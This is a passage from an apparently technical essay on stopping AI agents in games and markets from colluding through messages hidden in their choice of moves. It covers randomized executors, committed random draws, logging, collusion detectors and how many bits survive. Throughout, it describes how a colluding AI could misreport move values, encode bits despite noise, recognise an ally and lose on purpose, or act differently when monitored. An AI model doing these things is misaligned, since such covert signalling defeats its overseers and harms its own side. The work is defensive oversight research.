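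A contest executor can remove comments, unusual formatting and unneeded digits in the same way, but it still needs a random draw or a fixed rule to counter messages hidden in the choice of move.

### Who says which moves are equal

If the AI supplies the values, it can encode its message in them. Suppose the executor treats moves within one percentage point of the best as equal, so it draws among the four good moves, which win 51 to 52 percent of the time. An AI that wants D can report the other three as two or three points worse than they are. D is then the only move left to draw, so the AI can again send 2 bits through its choice of move. Many honest evaluators make errors that large, so the false values would be hard to recognize.

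Requiring a longer list helps only partly. The sender can still signal 1 bit per move if the list must have at least two moves, or 0.415 bits if it must have at least three, the same as under a quantilizer.

The AI can also influence an evaluator indirectly. A language model that reads the AI's explanation of its move may accept a misleading argument, and a program trained on the AI's games may learn its false preferences. A copy of the same AI is also a poor choice of evaluator. Xu and colleagues had 20 language models bid in simulated auctions and measured the part of each bid that public information couldn't explain. The correlation in this part was 0.053 between two deployments of the same model and 0.0001 between different models. The effect is small, but it appeared without any attempt to coordinate.

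An overseer's three main alternatives to the AI's own values are a weaker program it trusts, several such programs, and a fixed rule. The table compares how much each reduces move quality when one of the four moves is secretly four percentage points better than the others. Each trusted program is assumed to recognize that move independently half the time and never to single out a wrong one. If a program recognizes the move, the executor plays it. Otherwise, the executor draws at random from all four.

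| Source of the values | Average loss, in percentage points | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 0 | The AI can send 2 bits per move |
| One weaker program | 1.5 | It misses half of the good moves |
| Three programs, any one of which can single out a move | 0.375 | One compromised program can dictate some moves |
| Three programs, two of which must agree | 1.5 | A compromised program can still tip close votes |
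| A fixed rule that treats all four as equal | 3.0 | It never recognizes the better move |

With three programs, the overseer has to choose between strength and security. Letting any one of them single out a move cuts the loss to a quarter of what it is with one program. But if one program secretly helps the sender, it can choose the move on the quarter of turns when the other two don't single one out. Requiring two votes prevents this but loses the entire gain in strength.

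Programs from different developers may also make the same mistakes. Xu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Spiro in which the forecasting errors of three independently developed models had correlations of 0.77 to 0.78. Judging a chess position resembles forecasting, since both have a right answer that good programs approach. Averaging three evaluators would shrink the typical error by 42 percent if their errors were independent, but by only 8 percent if their errors had a correlation of 0.77.

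Fixed rules work best where it is obvious which choices are equal. An executor can treat mirror-image moves on a symmetric board as equal without loss. It can round every bid up to the next 1 percent of the price, which costs half a percent on average and removes any code in the last digits. In chess, few moves are so obviously equal, and a rule simple enough to write in advance would miss most of the equal moves or treat good and bad moves alike.

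### Proving that the draws were fair

An opponent may suspect that the executor's "random" moves are the moves its owners wanted, and a *commitment* lets people check. The overseer publishes a code computed from a secret *seed*, the number the executor uses to generate all its draws. Nobody can work out the seed from the code, and the overseer can't later find a different seed that produces the same code.

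1. Before the contest, the overseer picks a long random seed and publishes its commitment.
2. The other side's overseer then adds a random number of its own, which the executor combines with the secret seed.
3. The executor computes each turn's draw from the combined seed and the turn number.
4. At an agreed time, the overseer reveals the secret seed. Anyone can check it against the commitment and recompute every draw.

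The second step matters because an overseer could otherwise try thousands of seeds and commit to the one with the most convenient draws. People checking random tie-breaking also need the exact version of the evaluator to reconstruct the list of equal moves.

A rival who learns the seed during the contest can predict the draws. For example, if each player secretly picks heads or tails and the rival wins by matching, the rival would win every round instead of half of them.

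Revealing the seed can help the receiver even after the contest, because a receiver that has saved the game can decode it later. With trembles, the seed shows which moves were random, so at a rate of 20 percent the receiver gets the full 1.60 bits per move. Under randomized response with $\varepsilon=1$, the leak rises from 0.17 to 0.60 bits. Gray gave the same warning about fuzzy time, which loses much of its effect if an attacker can work out the random intervals afterward.

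Random tie-breaking avoids this problem when every submission is in the near-tie set, because the draw doesn't depend on which of those moves the AI submitted. The overseer can publish the seed after each game, as long as the next game uses a new one. With trembles or randomized response, it is safer to show the seed only to an auditor both sides trust, or to delay publishing it until any hidden message would be useless.

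### Keeping the intended moves on record

Randomness can give a dishonest AI an excuse. Suppose the executor uses a tremble rate of 20 percent, spread evenly over five moves, one of which is the blunder E. If the AI never asks for E, E still appears on 4 percent of turns. If the AI asks for E on 5 percent of turns, the figure rises to 8 percent. Someone who sees only the executed moves can't tell whether the AI asked for a particular E, since the chance that it did is only 52.5 percent.

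The overseer would need about 370 moves to tell the two rates apart with a 5 percent risk of error in either direction. If the executor logs intended moves, the overseer can see when the AI asks for E, and has a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one request within 59 moves. The receiver has no such record, so the log gives the overseer an advantage that random moves alone do not.

A useful log contains the position, the submission, the evaluator's values, the random draw, the executed move and the time of each step. The AI must not be able to edit the log. It must also be hidden from the receiver, because it contains the signal that the executor removed.

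An auditor still can't tell from the log why the AI preferred one good move to another. Pandey and colleagues proved that a message can reveal an extra private bit while having exactly the expected distribution and results for every task. To rule this out in general, an auditor needs a trusted record of what the sender knew when it sent each message. An overseer could create this record by saving everything the AI saw before each turn. The overseer could then change an irrelevant fact, such as a password, rerun the turn, and check whether the AI's choices shift. But an AI that recognizes the test could behave honestly during it.

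### Statistical tests for collusion

Recent research tests for collusion mostly in markets and conversations, but several results apply to logged moves. Xu and colleagues proved that some collusion can't be detected by any test that uses only one bidder's history. In their design, each bidder's own bids look exactly as they would under honest competition, so a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate also flags only 5 percent of colluders, however much data is used. Tests that compared pairs of bidders detected the collusion reliably in simulation.

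Pairwise tests can fail in real markets because innocent bidders also behave alike. In 77,684 bids from an Ethereum auction, Xu and colleagues found so much ordinary similarity that a test limited to 5 percent false alarms could flag only correlations above a threshold of 0.50 to 0.81, depending on how they filtered the data. Collecting more bids did not lower the threshold. This problem is likely to be worse in a contest between two AIs, because a good reply always depends on the opponent's last move.

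Xu and colleagues also found that the correlation between copies of a model fell from 0.070 to about zero as they raised the setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words. The models themselves supplied this randomness, so the result supports randomized execution only by analogy.

Other tests measure results. *Colosseum* (2026) compares what a group of AI agents achieved with the best result for its assigned goal. This could expose an AI that loses on purpose, but not one that signals by choosing between equally good moves, because that choice doesn't worsen the result. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) screens 18 simulated scenarios for stable prices and bids that move together, then intervenes in the most suspicious ones to test for collusion.

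Monitors that read what AIs write have done poorly. Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, built a market in which one seller used the first letter of its message to secretly tell another to keep or lower its price. A monitor that read only the first seller's messages found no collusion in any of 50 markets, including 20 that used the code. Another monitor read every seller's messages and flagged nine of the ten markets that had no collusion. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) argues that reading the AIs' reasoning also misses collusion in pricing. It suggests adding tests of market outcomes, which may not identify the responsible agent, and giving agents hypothetical situations, which they may recognize as tests.

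Denamganaï's own test did better by checking who reacts to a message. It reworded each message without changing its meaning, then compared the partner's reaction with that of a copy that didn't know the code. On a scale where 1 means that only the partner reacted, and reacted completely, the gap was 0.59 with the code alone and close to zero in the three kinds of market without a code. The test can't detect codes carried by meaning, so it would miss most signals in moves. It also requires rerunning the receiver, so the opposing side would have to cooperate.

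Many studies score a detector by the chance that it ranks a random guilty case above a random innocent one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In Pandey and colleagues' routing experiment, a monitor given the sender's method for choosing messages scored 0.645 on single messages and 0.972 on groups of 16. The monitor scored only 0.540 on single messages when the sender also preserved the ordinary distribution of messages.

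The best collusion-detection scores so far come from examining models' internal activity. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of four open models during committee discussions, some with instructions to collude. They tested the classifiers on blackjack games in which card counters passed hidden signals in public. The best method for each model scored 0.99 to 1.00, while a Claude model given the transcripts and some examples caught only 11 of 20 colluding runs.

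No single method was best everywhere, so an overseer wouldn't know in advance which one to trust. The classifiers also carried over only partly to cases where models began colluding without instructions. Rose and colleagues cite later work by Das and colleagues in which detection at a fixed threshold could drop sharply once the models knew they were being monitored. In a contest, each overseer could examine only its own AI this way.

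False alarms matter because most games are probably innocent. If 10 games in 1,000 contain a signal, a test that catches 90 percent of them with a 5 percent false-alarm rate produces about 58 alarms, only nine of them correct. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, nine alarms in ten would be correct. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes using known innocent runs to set the alarm threshold for a false-alarm rate of 1 or 0.1 percent, but Ghanem has not yet measured how well the detector works. For a contest, the innocent runs could be games against an opponent that can't know any code.

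An overseer who checks the log after every move will eventually see something odd by chance. Rose and colleagues describe a standard remedy that keeps a running score of the evidence. Suppose an honest AI asks for E on 1 percent of turns and a sender on 5 percent. The score starts at 1, each request for E multiplies it by 5, and every other move multiplies it by 0.96. If the overseer raises an alarm only when the score reaches 20, an honest AI has at most a 5 percent chance of setting it off, however long the contest lasts. Three requests for E in the first 47 moves would raise the alarm.

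A result of zero also needs checking. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) reanalyzed a real case of AI agents coordinating and found that every unexplained zero in its results came from a software bug. An overseer can check for such bugs by planting known signals and seeing whether the detector finds them. But nobody should train the AI to avoid setting off the detector. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that training against a monitor for open collusion would encourage agents to find less visible ways to collude.

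### Actions to leave out of the draw

Some actions should not be chosen by lottery, even if the AI's choice among them might carry a message. If one of five options is irreversible and the executor uses a tremble rate of 20 percent, it will take that option by chance on 4 percent of turns. Over 40 turns, the chance of taking it at least once is about 80 percent. That may be acceptable when the option is a bad chess move, but not when it means deleting records, signing a contract or giving a patient a drug.

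Other actions need a person who is accountable for them. Someone who loses a job or is refused a loan can reasonably ask for a reason, which a random draw does not provide. Two choices that an evaluator rates as equal may also affect different people, and the scores may not reflect that.

The overseer has to list these actions before the contest, because an AI that could label an action irreversible could use the label to avoid the draw. If an action left out of the draw happens only when the AI asks for it, the receiver can also read it as a clear signal. A message in the AI's proposal survives a person's approval, so the person should instead see the acceptable options from an independent source and choose without knowing which one the AI prefers. This takes time and gives up the AI's judgment on that decision, so it is practical only for a short list of actions.

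## What randomizing costs in a contest

An executor that limits signaling also changes how well its own side plays. A *tradeoff curve* plots how much performance an honest AI loses against how many fewer bits per move a dishonest AI can signal.

### The price of each bit

The table places the earlier designs on such a curve, using the position whose five moves win with probabilities 0.52, 0.52, 0.515, 0.51 and 0.40. A sender that chooses freely among the four good moves can signal 2 bits before any randomization. All figures are calculated for this position only.

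| Design | Bits removed | Cost to an honest player, in percentage points | Cost per bit removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tremble rate of 20 percent, all five moves | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Tremble rate of 20 percent, four good moves | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.09 |
| Quantilizer, top half | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Quantilizer, top three-quarters | 1.59 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Randomized response, $\varepsilon=1$, four good moves | 1.83 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
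| Randomized response, $\varepsilon=1$, all five moves | 1.86 | 2.0 | 1.08 |
| Random tie-breaking | 2 | 0.375 | 0.19 |
| Coarsening (always play A) | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Both designs that sometimes play the blunder lose a lot of points for the number of bits they remove. Among the other random designs, once the executor removes more than 1 bit, removing each further bit loses more points than the one before. Moving from the top-half quantilizer to the top three-quarters loses 0.28 points per extra bit, while moving from randomized response to random tie-breaking loses 0.66.

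An overseer can also get a tradeoff between those of two designs by having the executor toss a weighted coin each turn to decide which one to use. The performance loss is then the weighted average of the two designs' losses, and the leak is at most the weighted average of their leaks. The 20 percent tremble is therefore pointless here, even over good moves only, because using the top-half quantilizer on 85 percent of turns and letting the AI choose freely on the rest removes at least as many bits without any loss in performance.

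Coarsening looks like the best design of all, but only because the table leaves out what an opponent can do with a predictable player.

### Where the losses fall

A small average loss per move can hide large losses on a few turns. Suppose that on 38 of a game's 40 turns, trembling lowers the winning chance by an average of 0.1 percentage points per turn. On each of the other two turns, one move keeps the winning chance at 52 percent and the other 29 legal moves cut it to 20 percent. With a tremble rate of 20 percent over all 30 moves, the executor misses the only good move 19 percent of the time, for an average loss of 6.2 points on each of those turns. The average over all 40 turns is only 0.4 points per turn, which sounds harmless even though those two turns account for about three-quarters of the total loss.

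*Elo World* (Murphy, 2019) describes a tournament, run partly as a joke, that included the chess program Stockfish with random moves mixed in. One opponent moved its pieces as close as possible to the enemy king, without planning. Stockfish played sound moves against it until its fifth turn, when a random pawn move allowed immediate checkmate.

Random tie-breaking largely avoids this problem. In a sharp position the near-tie set contains only one move, so the executor always plays it. But if the evaluator wrongly rates one of the losing moves as equal to the good one, the executor will play the losing move half the time, for an average loss of 16 points, more than twice the loss from the tremble in the same position.

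### How small losses add up

A short derivation connects the loss on each move to the loss over a whole game. Let $V_t$ be the honest AI's chance of winning just before its turn $t$, against a particular opponent, if the executor made no further changes. The executed move lowers this chance by some amount $\ell_t$, which is zero if the executor plays the intended move. The opponent's reply may then raise or lower the chance, but on average it does neither, because $V_t$ already takes the opponent's likely replies into account. At the end of the game the chance is 1 or 0. Adding up all the changes over $n$ turns gives

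$$W_{\text{without noise}}-W_{\text{with noise}}=\text{average of }(\ell_1+\dots+\ell_n)\le n\,\ell_{\max},$$

where $W$ is the probability of winning and $\ell_{\max}$ is the largest average loss that the executor can cause on any turn.

If all 40 turns of a game resembled the five-move position, a 20 percent tremble over the good moves would lower a player's chance of winning by 3 percentage points in total. Random tie-breaking would lower it by 15 points, for example from 52 percent to 37 percent. The loss of 0.375 points per move from random tie-breaking is therefore small only if such positions are rare or the game is short.

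Small errors can do less harm in real games. Stockfish's developers scale its evaluations so that an advantage of one pawn means a 50 percent chance of winning against an equally strong opponent, while an evaluation of zero means a nearly certain draw. A move that loses a tenth of a pawn in a level position will usually leave the game drawn. Several such errors in a row can still add up to a lost position, so a test that adds noise to only one or two moves would underestimate the harm of adding it to all of them.

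The derivation also assumes that neither side adjusts to the noise. An opponent that knows about the executor can steer the game toward sharp positions, where a random move does the most damage. An honest AI can reduce the loss by avoiding those positions, but it may then have to give up the lines of play it handles best.

### Spending a noise budget

Losses from randomizing add up across turns, so an overseer can limit the total loss for a game and randomize most on the turns where it does the least harm. Suppose a game has 40 turns, with two possible moves on each. The moves differ by 0.1 percentage points on 20 turns, by 1 point on ten turns, and by 20 points on the remaining ten. The overseer is willing to lose 1 point per game.

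If the executor applies the same tremble rate on every turn, the rate can be at most 0.94 percent, because the ten sharp turns account for almost all of the permitted 1-point loss. This removes about 1.7 of the 40 bits that the moves could carry. If the executor instead picks between the two moves with equal probability on the 20 quiet turns and doesn't randomize on the other turns, the loss is the same 1 point, but 20 bits are removed.

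A sender can still signal one bit on each of the ten sharp turns, but would have to play the worse move half the time, losing an average of 10 points per turn. The ten turns with a 1-point gap are more of a concern, because the sender loses only half a point for each bit. Randomizing to remove that bit makes an honest player lose the same half-point, ten times the loss on a quiet turn.

The best possible allocation follows from putting a price $c$ on each bit, in percentage points. If the moves on turn $t$ differ by $g_t$ and the executor plays the worse one with probability $e_t$, an honest player loses $e_t g_t$ and the sender loses $h(e_t)$ bits, where $h$ is the entropy of a two-way choice. The executor should minimize

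$$\sum_t \big(e_t\,g_t-c\,h(e_t)\big).$$

Setting the derivative to zero for each turn gives

$$e_t=\frac{1}{1+2^{\,g_t/c}} .$$

Equally good moves get even odds. When the gap between two moves equals the most points worth giving up to remove one bit, the worse move gets a probability of one-third. When the gap is five times that amount, it gets 3 percent. These odds follow the exponential rule from the rate-distortion calculation, applied to two moves. In the 40-turn example, this rule removes 20.8 bits within the same 1-point budget, so the simpler rule of randomizing only the closest choices comes within 4 percent of the best result.

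As with the near-tie set, these odds must come from the evaluator and not from the AI.

### Games in which chance is part of good play

In some games a player should randomize even if nobody suspects a hidden message. Poker opponents will fold when a player who never bluffs bets a strong hand, and they will call a player who bluffs too often. An equilibrium strategy in such games sets how often to make each move, and an opponent gains nothing from knowing those frequencies.

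A simplified round of poker shows the difference between this kind of mixing and added noise. The pot holds $100. A player has a hand that is certain to win or certain to lose, with equal probability, and can bet $50 or check. If the player bets, the opponent can call or fold. The player should always bet a winning hand and bluff with a losing hand one time in three. The player then collects an average of $66.67 per round, whatever the opponent does. The table gives the calculated results for other betting rules when the opponent knows the rule and responds optimally.

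| Rule | Losing hands that the player bets | Average collected per round |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proportions | 33% | $66.67 |
| Tremble rate of 20 percent, player adjusts for it | 30% | $65.00 |
| Tremble rate of 20 percent, player ignores it | 37% | $63.33 |
| Even draw between bluffing and checking a loser | 50% | $62.50 |
| Coarsening (always check a loser) | 0% | $50.00 |

Trembles make the player check some winners and bluff with too many losers, so the opponent should always call. A player who expects the trembles can recover half of the loss by planning fewer bluffs. The even draw does worse than the trembles, although an evaluator would rate bluffing and checking as equal. The two moves are equal only against an opponent who also plays the equilibrium strategy, and an executor that treats them as interchangeable gives the opponent a reason to change strategy. Coarsening loses the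 most, because the opponent can safely fold to every bet.

The remedy is to have an independent program compute how often to bet each kind of hand, and to have the executor draw in those proportions. The player loses nothing, and the sender no longer chooses when to bluff. The method needs a trusted program that can solve the game, and for large games the solution will only be approximate.

Chess and Go don't require this kind of mixing, because both players see the whole position and some fixed plan is at least as good as any random one. Randomness can still help against an opponent that has prepared for particular moves.

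### Chess programs with added chance

AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, provides the closest measured example of random tie-breaking. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) report in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* that in 1,000 games against the 2016 version of Stockfish, it won 155 and lost 6. In another match, Stockfish had a book of prepared opening moves, and AlphaZero slightly randomized its openings so that the games would not keep repeating.

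Leela Chess Zero, a project that builds a program similar to AlphaZero, reports the settings AlphaZero used to randomize its moves in *AlphaZero paper, and Lc0 v0.19.1* (2018). For the first 15 moves, AlphaZero picked at random among moves whose estimated value was within 1 percent of the best. The odds only slightly favored moves it had examined more. At the reported setting, a move examined 1,000 times as often as another would be only twice as likely to be played.

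By the bound above, randomizing 15 moves with a margin of 1 point each could lose at most 15 points, if the values were accurate. The actual loss is unclear. Silver and colleagues say that the randomization led to more lost games, though AlphaZero still won the match by a large margin. The Leela Chess Zero project reports, with some surprise, that the randomization improved the win rate. Both can be true if fewer games ended in draws, but neither source separates the effect of the randomization from that of the opening book. In the forum thread *Alphazero news*, a member of the AlphaZero team, speaking personally, guessed that random openings may have taken Stockfish out of its prepared moves sooner. Because AlphaZero also supplied its own move values, the match is evidence about how choosing randomly among near-tied moves affects results, but not about the security of doing so.

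Randomizing among moves that are not nearly tied weakens play far more. Stockfish has a skill setting that weakens it for human opponents. According to the chess website Lichess, the program finds four candidate moves, adds a random amount to each one's score, and plays the move with the highest adjusted score. In fast games, skill level 11 is about 143 points stronger than level 10 on the Elo scale of chess strength, which gives it an expected score of 69 percent, according to a 2019 Stockfish code change reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20190701-1207*. A tester in *Stockfish 10 x64 Level ELO's (WIP)* found that the program at full strength beat the first weakened level about 99 percent of the time.

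These measurements come from a handicap designed to lose games, so they overstate how much strength a careful executor would lose. Some of the loss also comes from the search for candidates. *Useful data*, from the Stockfish project's wiki, reports how much weaker Stockfish 15.1 plays when it must properly evaluate several moves in the time it would normally spend finding the best one. It loses 97 Elo points when evaluating two moves and 235 when evaluating five, which correspond to expected scores of 36 and 21 percent against the same program searching only for the best move. An overseer can avoid this loss by paying for enough computing to run the evaluator on its own hardware with sufficient time.

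A tremble rate of 100 percent makes play purely random. The discussion *chess elo of random play* estimates the strength of such play at roughly 477 Elo, on a scale where the best programs are around 3,600. Contributors warn that the estimate depends on which partly random programs fill the gap between the two. Small effects are hard to measure because strong programs draw most of their games. Stockfish's developers say that accurate comparisons typically take tens of thousands of games. An overseer would need a test of that size to measure how much a mild executor weakens play.

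### Play kept near a human anchor

There are better measurements of the anchor designs. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) tried to build programs that play well and still resemble human players. Their anchor policy was a neural network trained to imitate human moves. A search program then looked for better moves, with an adjustable penalty for departing from the anchor.

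In chess and Go, the search program played 1,000 games per setting against the anchor alone. At some settings it won more than 90 percent of the games and also predicted human moves better than the anchor did. For chess players rated around 1900, search raised the share of moves predicted correctly from 53.2 to 54.3 percent. The experiment shows how much strength a program can gain while staying close to an anchor, but not how much the penalty weakens it, because the opponent was the anchor and not an unrestricted program.

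Their tests in Diplomacy did include unrestricted programs. In this board game, seven players submit their orders at the same time, and an average player scores 14.3 percent. With a strong penalty, the program matched human moves as well as the anchor did and scored 1.4 times as much. With a weak penalty, it scored about 5 percent more than programs that searched without one. In games among a pool of eight programs, it averaged 32.9 percent, and its closest rival, which had no penalty, averaged 31.3 percent.

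That last lead is only about 1.6 standard errors, so it may be luck. Diplomacy also rewards working with others, and playing like the rest of the pool may make that easier. This benefit wouldn't apply in a two-player game of pure conflict. It is safer to conclude only that a weak pull toward a sensible anchor did not measurably hurt performance in Diplomacy.

Jacob and colleagues also proved that, when two players have exactly opposed interests, this method brings them close to an equilibrium. As the penalty for departing from the anchor shrinks, the most either player could gain by switching strategy shrinks in proportion, so a small penalty can leave an opponent little to exploit.

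Their limit on how far play strays from the anchor is less useful against signaling. The KL bound shows that divergence from the anchor caps leakage, and their theorem limits that divergence to the largest possible reward divided by the penalty weight. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the strong penalty of 0.1 allows 14.4 bits per turn. But the program chose among at most 30 candidate actions, which can carry only 4.9 bits, so an overseer would still need the per-turn cap on divergence.

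### Repeated actions in Atari games

Researchers who train AI on Atari games add noise to the controls for a different reason, which is to stop programs from scoring well by memorizing a sequence of button presses. Memorizing works without noise because the games respond identically every time. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado and colleagues (2017) introduced *sticky actions*, which ignore the program's choice with a set probability and repeat its previous action. They tested three programs at a probability of 25 percent. The Brute memorizes successful sequences, while Sarsa and DQN learn to respond to what is on the screen. The table shows the share of its noise-free score that each program kept, calculated from the published averages.

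| Game | The Brute | Sarsa | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 4% | 82% | 89% |
| Beam Rider | 38% | 88% | 97% |
| Freeway | 0% | 99% | 98% |
| Seaquest | 13% | 90% | 102% |
| Space Invaders | 10% | 81% | 102% |

With sticky actions, DQN's scores fell little or not at all, while the Brute's collapsed. *Dopamine* (2018), which describes a set of tools for such experiments, compared DQN with a stronger successor called Rainbow. Sticky actions usually lowered both programs' scores, though Rainbow scored higher with them than without them in Space Invaders. Rainbow still outperformed DQN when sticky actions were used.

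Randomizing did little harm in these tests partly because the programs trained with the noise and could learn to allow for it. An Atari program also acts many times a second, so repeating an action for one more moment rarely matters. Uniformly random replacements are riskier. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* gives the example of Q\*bert, whose hero hops around a pyramid and dies by jumping off the edge. A program facing sticky actions can stop pressing the button before it reaches the edge, but it has no such defense against a random jump. The earlier Pong experiment fits this explanation, since replacing actions at random 5 percent of the time made the player lose about a fifth of its games.

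These Atari programs date from 2018 or earlier, and current systems are far stronger. The contrast between the Brute and DQN may apply to them better than the scores do. An executor should hurt the performance of an AI that depends on long, exact sequences more than that of one that reconsiders after every move, and practice with the executor in place should reduce the loss.

### Who randomizes first

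Even a small loss in playing strength creates a problem when the other side doesn't accept the same loss. Suppose two rival overseers, A and B, would both benefit if their AIs colluded less. Each executor in use gives each side 2 points, but the side using it plays worse and loses 3 points to its rival. The numbers are invented to show the structure. Each cell of the table gives A's payoff and then B's.

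| | B randomizes | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A randomizes | 4, 4 | −1, 5 |
| A does not | 5, −1 | 0, 0 |

A and B each get 1 point more by not randomizing, whatever the other does. This makes the contest a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither randomizes and both get 0, although each would get 4 if both randomized.

The dilemma disappears if a side gains more from its own executor than it loses by randomizing. If the transfer falls from 3 points to 1, a side that randomizes alone gets 1 instead of 0, and each side should randomize whatever the other does. In the five-move position, random tie-breaking loses less than a fifth as much as randomized response over all five moves, and a difference of that size could decide whether anybody adopts an executor voluntarily.

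If the AIs can collude only after both have identified themselves, noise in one direction is enough to break the exchange, and a second executor adds nothing. Suppose the first executor is worth 4 points to each side but also transfers 3 points from the side that uses it to its rival. A side that randomizes alone then gets 1 point and its rival gets 7, while both get 0 if neither randomizes. Each side would rather randomize alone than have neither do it, but would much prefer that the other do it. The sides could take turns or draw lots.

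Who benefits also depends on what the AIs are signaling about. If A fears that its own AI will reveal A's plans, A's executor protects A, so A has a good reason to use one even if B doesn't. With deliberate losing, A's executor protects B instead. In the 2002 Connect-4 contest, a program lost on purpose after it recognized an ally from the ally's moves. If only A randomizes, B's AI can no longer tell when to lose, but A's AI can still recognize its ally from B's moves and lose on purpose. A then bears the drawbacks of randomizing while B gets the protection. A's executor would help A only by refusing to play the losing moves.

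A tournament organizer or market operator can avoid the dilemma by running the same executor for everyone. The transfers then roughly cancel if the sides are evenly matched, but not if one side is much stronger, because chance narrows the gap between them. A side that wins 70 percent of its games would win only half if both sides played entirely at random. Stronger competitors therefore have more to lose from a noisy rule, and they may accept random tie-breaking but refuse trembles.

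Without an organizer, each side needs to know that the other is randomizing. If both use the same public evaluator and near-tie sets of four moves, a side that always plays the top-rated move is soon easy to catch, because a fair draw would pick that move five times in a row only once in 1,024 tries. But catching a side that skips the draw on only one turn in ten takes about 390 moves, with a 5 percent risk of accusing an honest side and a 5 percent risk of missing a dishonest one. If each side commits to its random draws, the other can detect any skipped draw as soon as it can check the commitment.

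With reliable checks, each side can also promise to randomize for as long as the other does. Under the payoffs in the table, a side that cheats gains 1 point once and then loses 4 in every later contest. Keeping the promise is worthwhile if the chance of a further contest is always at least 20 percent. In a single contest, or the last of a series, the promise gives neither side a reason to keep randomizing.

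## Why a few surviving bits can matter

An overseer who accepts the drawbacks of randomizing still has to decide how much leakage to tolerate. The answer to a yes-or-no question needs only one bit, and some of those answers are very valuable to an opponent. Even a limit of 7 bits per game, less than the 8 bits a computer normally uses to store one letter, can therefore let important information through.

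### Noise slows a message down

Shannon's noisy-channel theorem implies that partial randomization can't stop a patient sender. If the executed moves depend at all on the moves the AI chooses, the channel has some capacity. Shannon explains in *The Zero Error Capacity of a Noisy Channel* that the sender can then make errors as rare as it likes by using long enough codes, provided its rate stays below that capacity. With four equally good moves and a tremble rate of 95 percent, the capacity is only 0.005 bits per move, but 100,000 moves could deliver several hundred bits almost without error.

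Shannon proved that no code is free of errors if every pair of inputs has some output in common. A tremble meets this condition because any intended move can lead to any move in the draw, so it rules out error-free signaling. This gives no practical protection, because the minimum error rate that the theorem guarantees is tiny. With four moves, a 20 percent tremble and 40 turns, it is less than one in $10^{52}$.

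The top-half quantilizer gives even less protection, because its one bit per move arrives without errors. The 20 percent tremble has a slightly higher capacity, but a sender with a short message would prefer the quantilizer.

The sender also gets feedback, because it sees every executed move. Shannon proved that feedback doesn't raise the capacity of a memoryless channel, one whose noise on each use is independent of earlier uses. However much the sender knows about the past, the receiver can't learn more from the next executed move, on average, than the channel's capacity. The theorem doesn't apply directly to a real game, because positions change with the executed moves, but the earlier leakage limits still hold.

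Feedback can still make reliable signaling much faster if the sender can stop as soon as the message is clear. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Channel coding with feedback* gives the example of a channel that flips 11 percent of its inputs, as a 22 percent tremble does when there are two moves. Reaching 90 percent of capacity takes about 3,000 channel uses without feedback, but about 200 on average with feedback and early stopping. If the length is fixed in advance, feedback helps very little.

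Suppose the executor applies randomized response at $\varepsilon=1$ to four good moves, and the sender transmits a single bit by asking for A every time to mean yes or B every time to mean no. A receiver that waits for 40 moves and then compares how often A and B were played is wrong 0.7 percent of the time. If it instead decides as soon as one count leads by five, it has the same error rate but needs only 16 moves on average. The sender sees the same counts, so it knows when the receiver has decided and can go back to playing normally.

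### Totals for a 40-move contest

If every turn of a 40-move contest offers the same choice among four good moves, the per-move capacities calculated earlier add up to about 48 bits for a 20 percent tremble over all five legal moves. The total is 46 bits if the tremble draws only from the four good moves, the version used from here on. Randomized response at $\varepsilon=1$ lets through about 7 bits.

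The table shows how many such contests each message would need if the sender could use the full capacity. The size of the 20,000-character document assumes compression to 2 bits per character.

| Message | Bits | Contests needed, 20 percent tremble | Contests needed, randomized response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally or stranger | 1 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| One of 16 agreed plans | 4 | 0.09 | 0.6 |
| Random password of eight letters | 38 | 0.8 | 5.5 |
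| Document | 40,000 | 870 | 5,900 |

Both executors protect well against the theft of a document, but the total number of bits that survive either one is too high to rule out AIs recognizing an ally or choosing a plan within one contest.

### Why short contests favor the overseer

The table flatters the sender, because capacity describes very long runs. In a short contest a few unlucky draws can ruin a message, so the sender has to include more redundancy. Polyanskiy, Poor and Verdú (2010), in *Channel Coding Rate in the Finite Blocklength Regime*, measured this penalty. The number of bits that $n$ moves can deliver with error probability $\eta$ is approximately

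$$nC-\sqrt{nV}\,Q^{-1}(\eta).$$

Here $C$ is the capacity and $V$ is the *dispersion*, the variance of the information one move conveys. The factor $Q^{-1}(\eta)$ rises as the sender demands more reliability, from 2.33 for a 1 percent error rate to 3.09 for 0.1 percent.

For the tremble, $V$ is 2.13. Capacity suggests 46 bits for 40 moves, but the formula gives about 25 bits at a 1 percent error rate and about 18 at 0.1 percent. These two figures could be off by a few bits because the formula is accurate only from roughly 100 moves upward.

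Randomized response imposes a heavier penalty. With a standard code that keeps errors below 1 percent, a sender needs about 85 moves, more than two contests, to identify one of 16 plans. Dividing 4 bits by the capacity of 0.17 bits per move suggests that 24 would be enough. An overseer can therefore gain a lot by shortening a contest or raising the penalty for acting on a misread signal.

A single bit is harder to suppress than a longer message. If yes and no are equally likely beforehand, a receiver facing randomized response at $\varepsilon=1$ reads the bit correctly 65 percent of the time after one move, 89 percent after ten and 96 percent after 20. Even at $\varepsilon=0.4$, which keeps the total leakage of a 40-move game under one bit, the receiver reads the bit correctly about 82 percent of the time by the end of the game.

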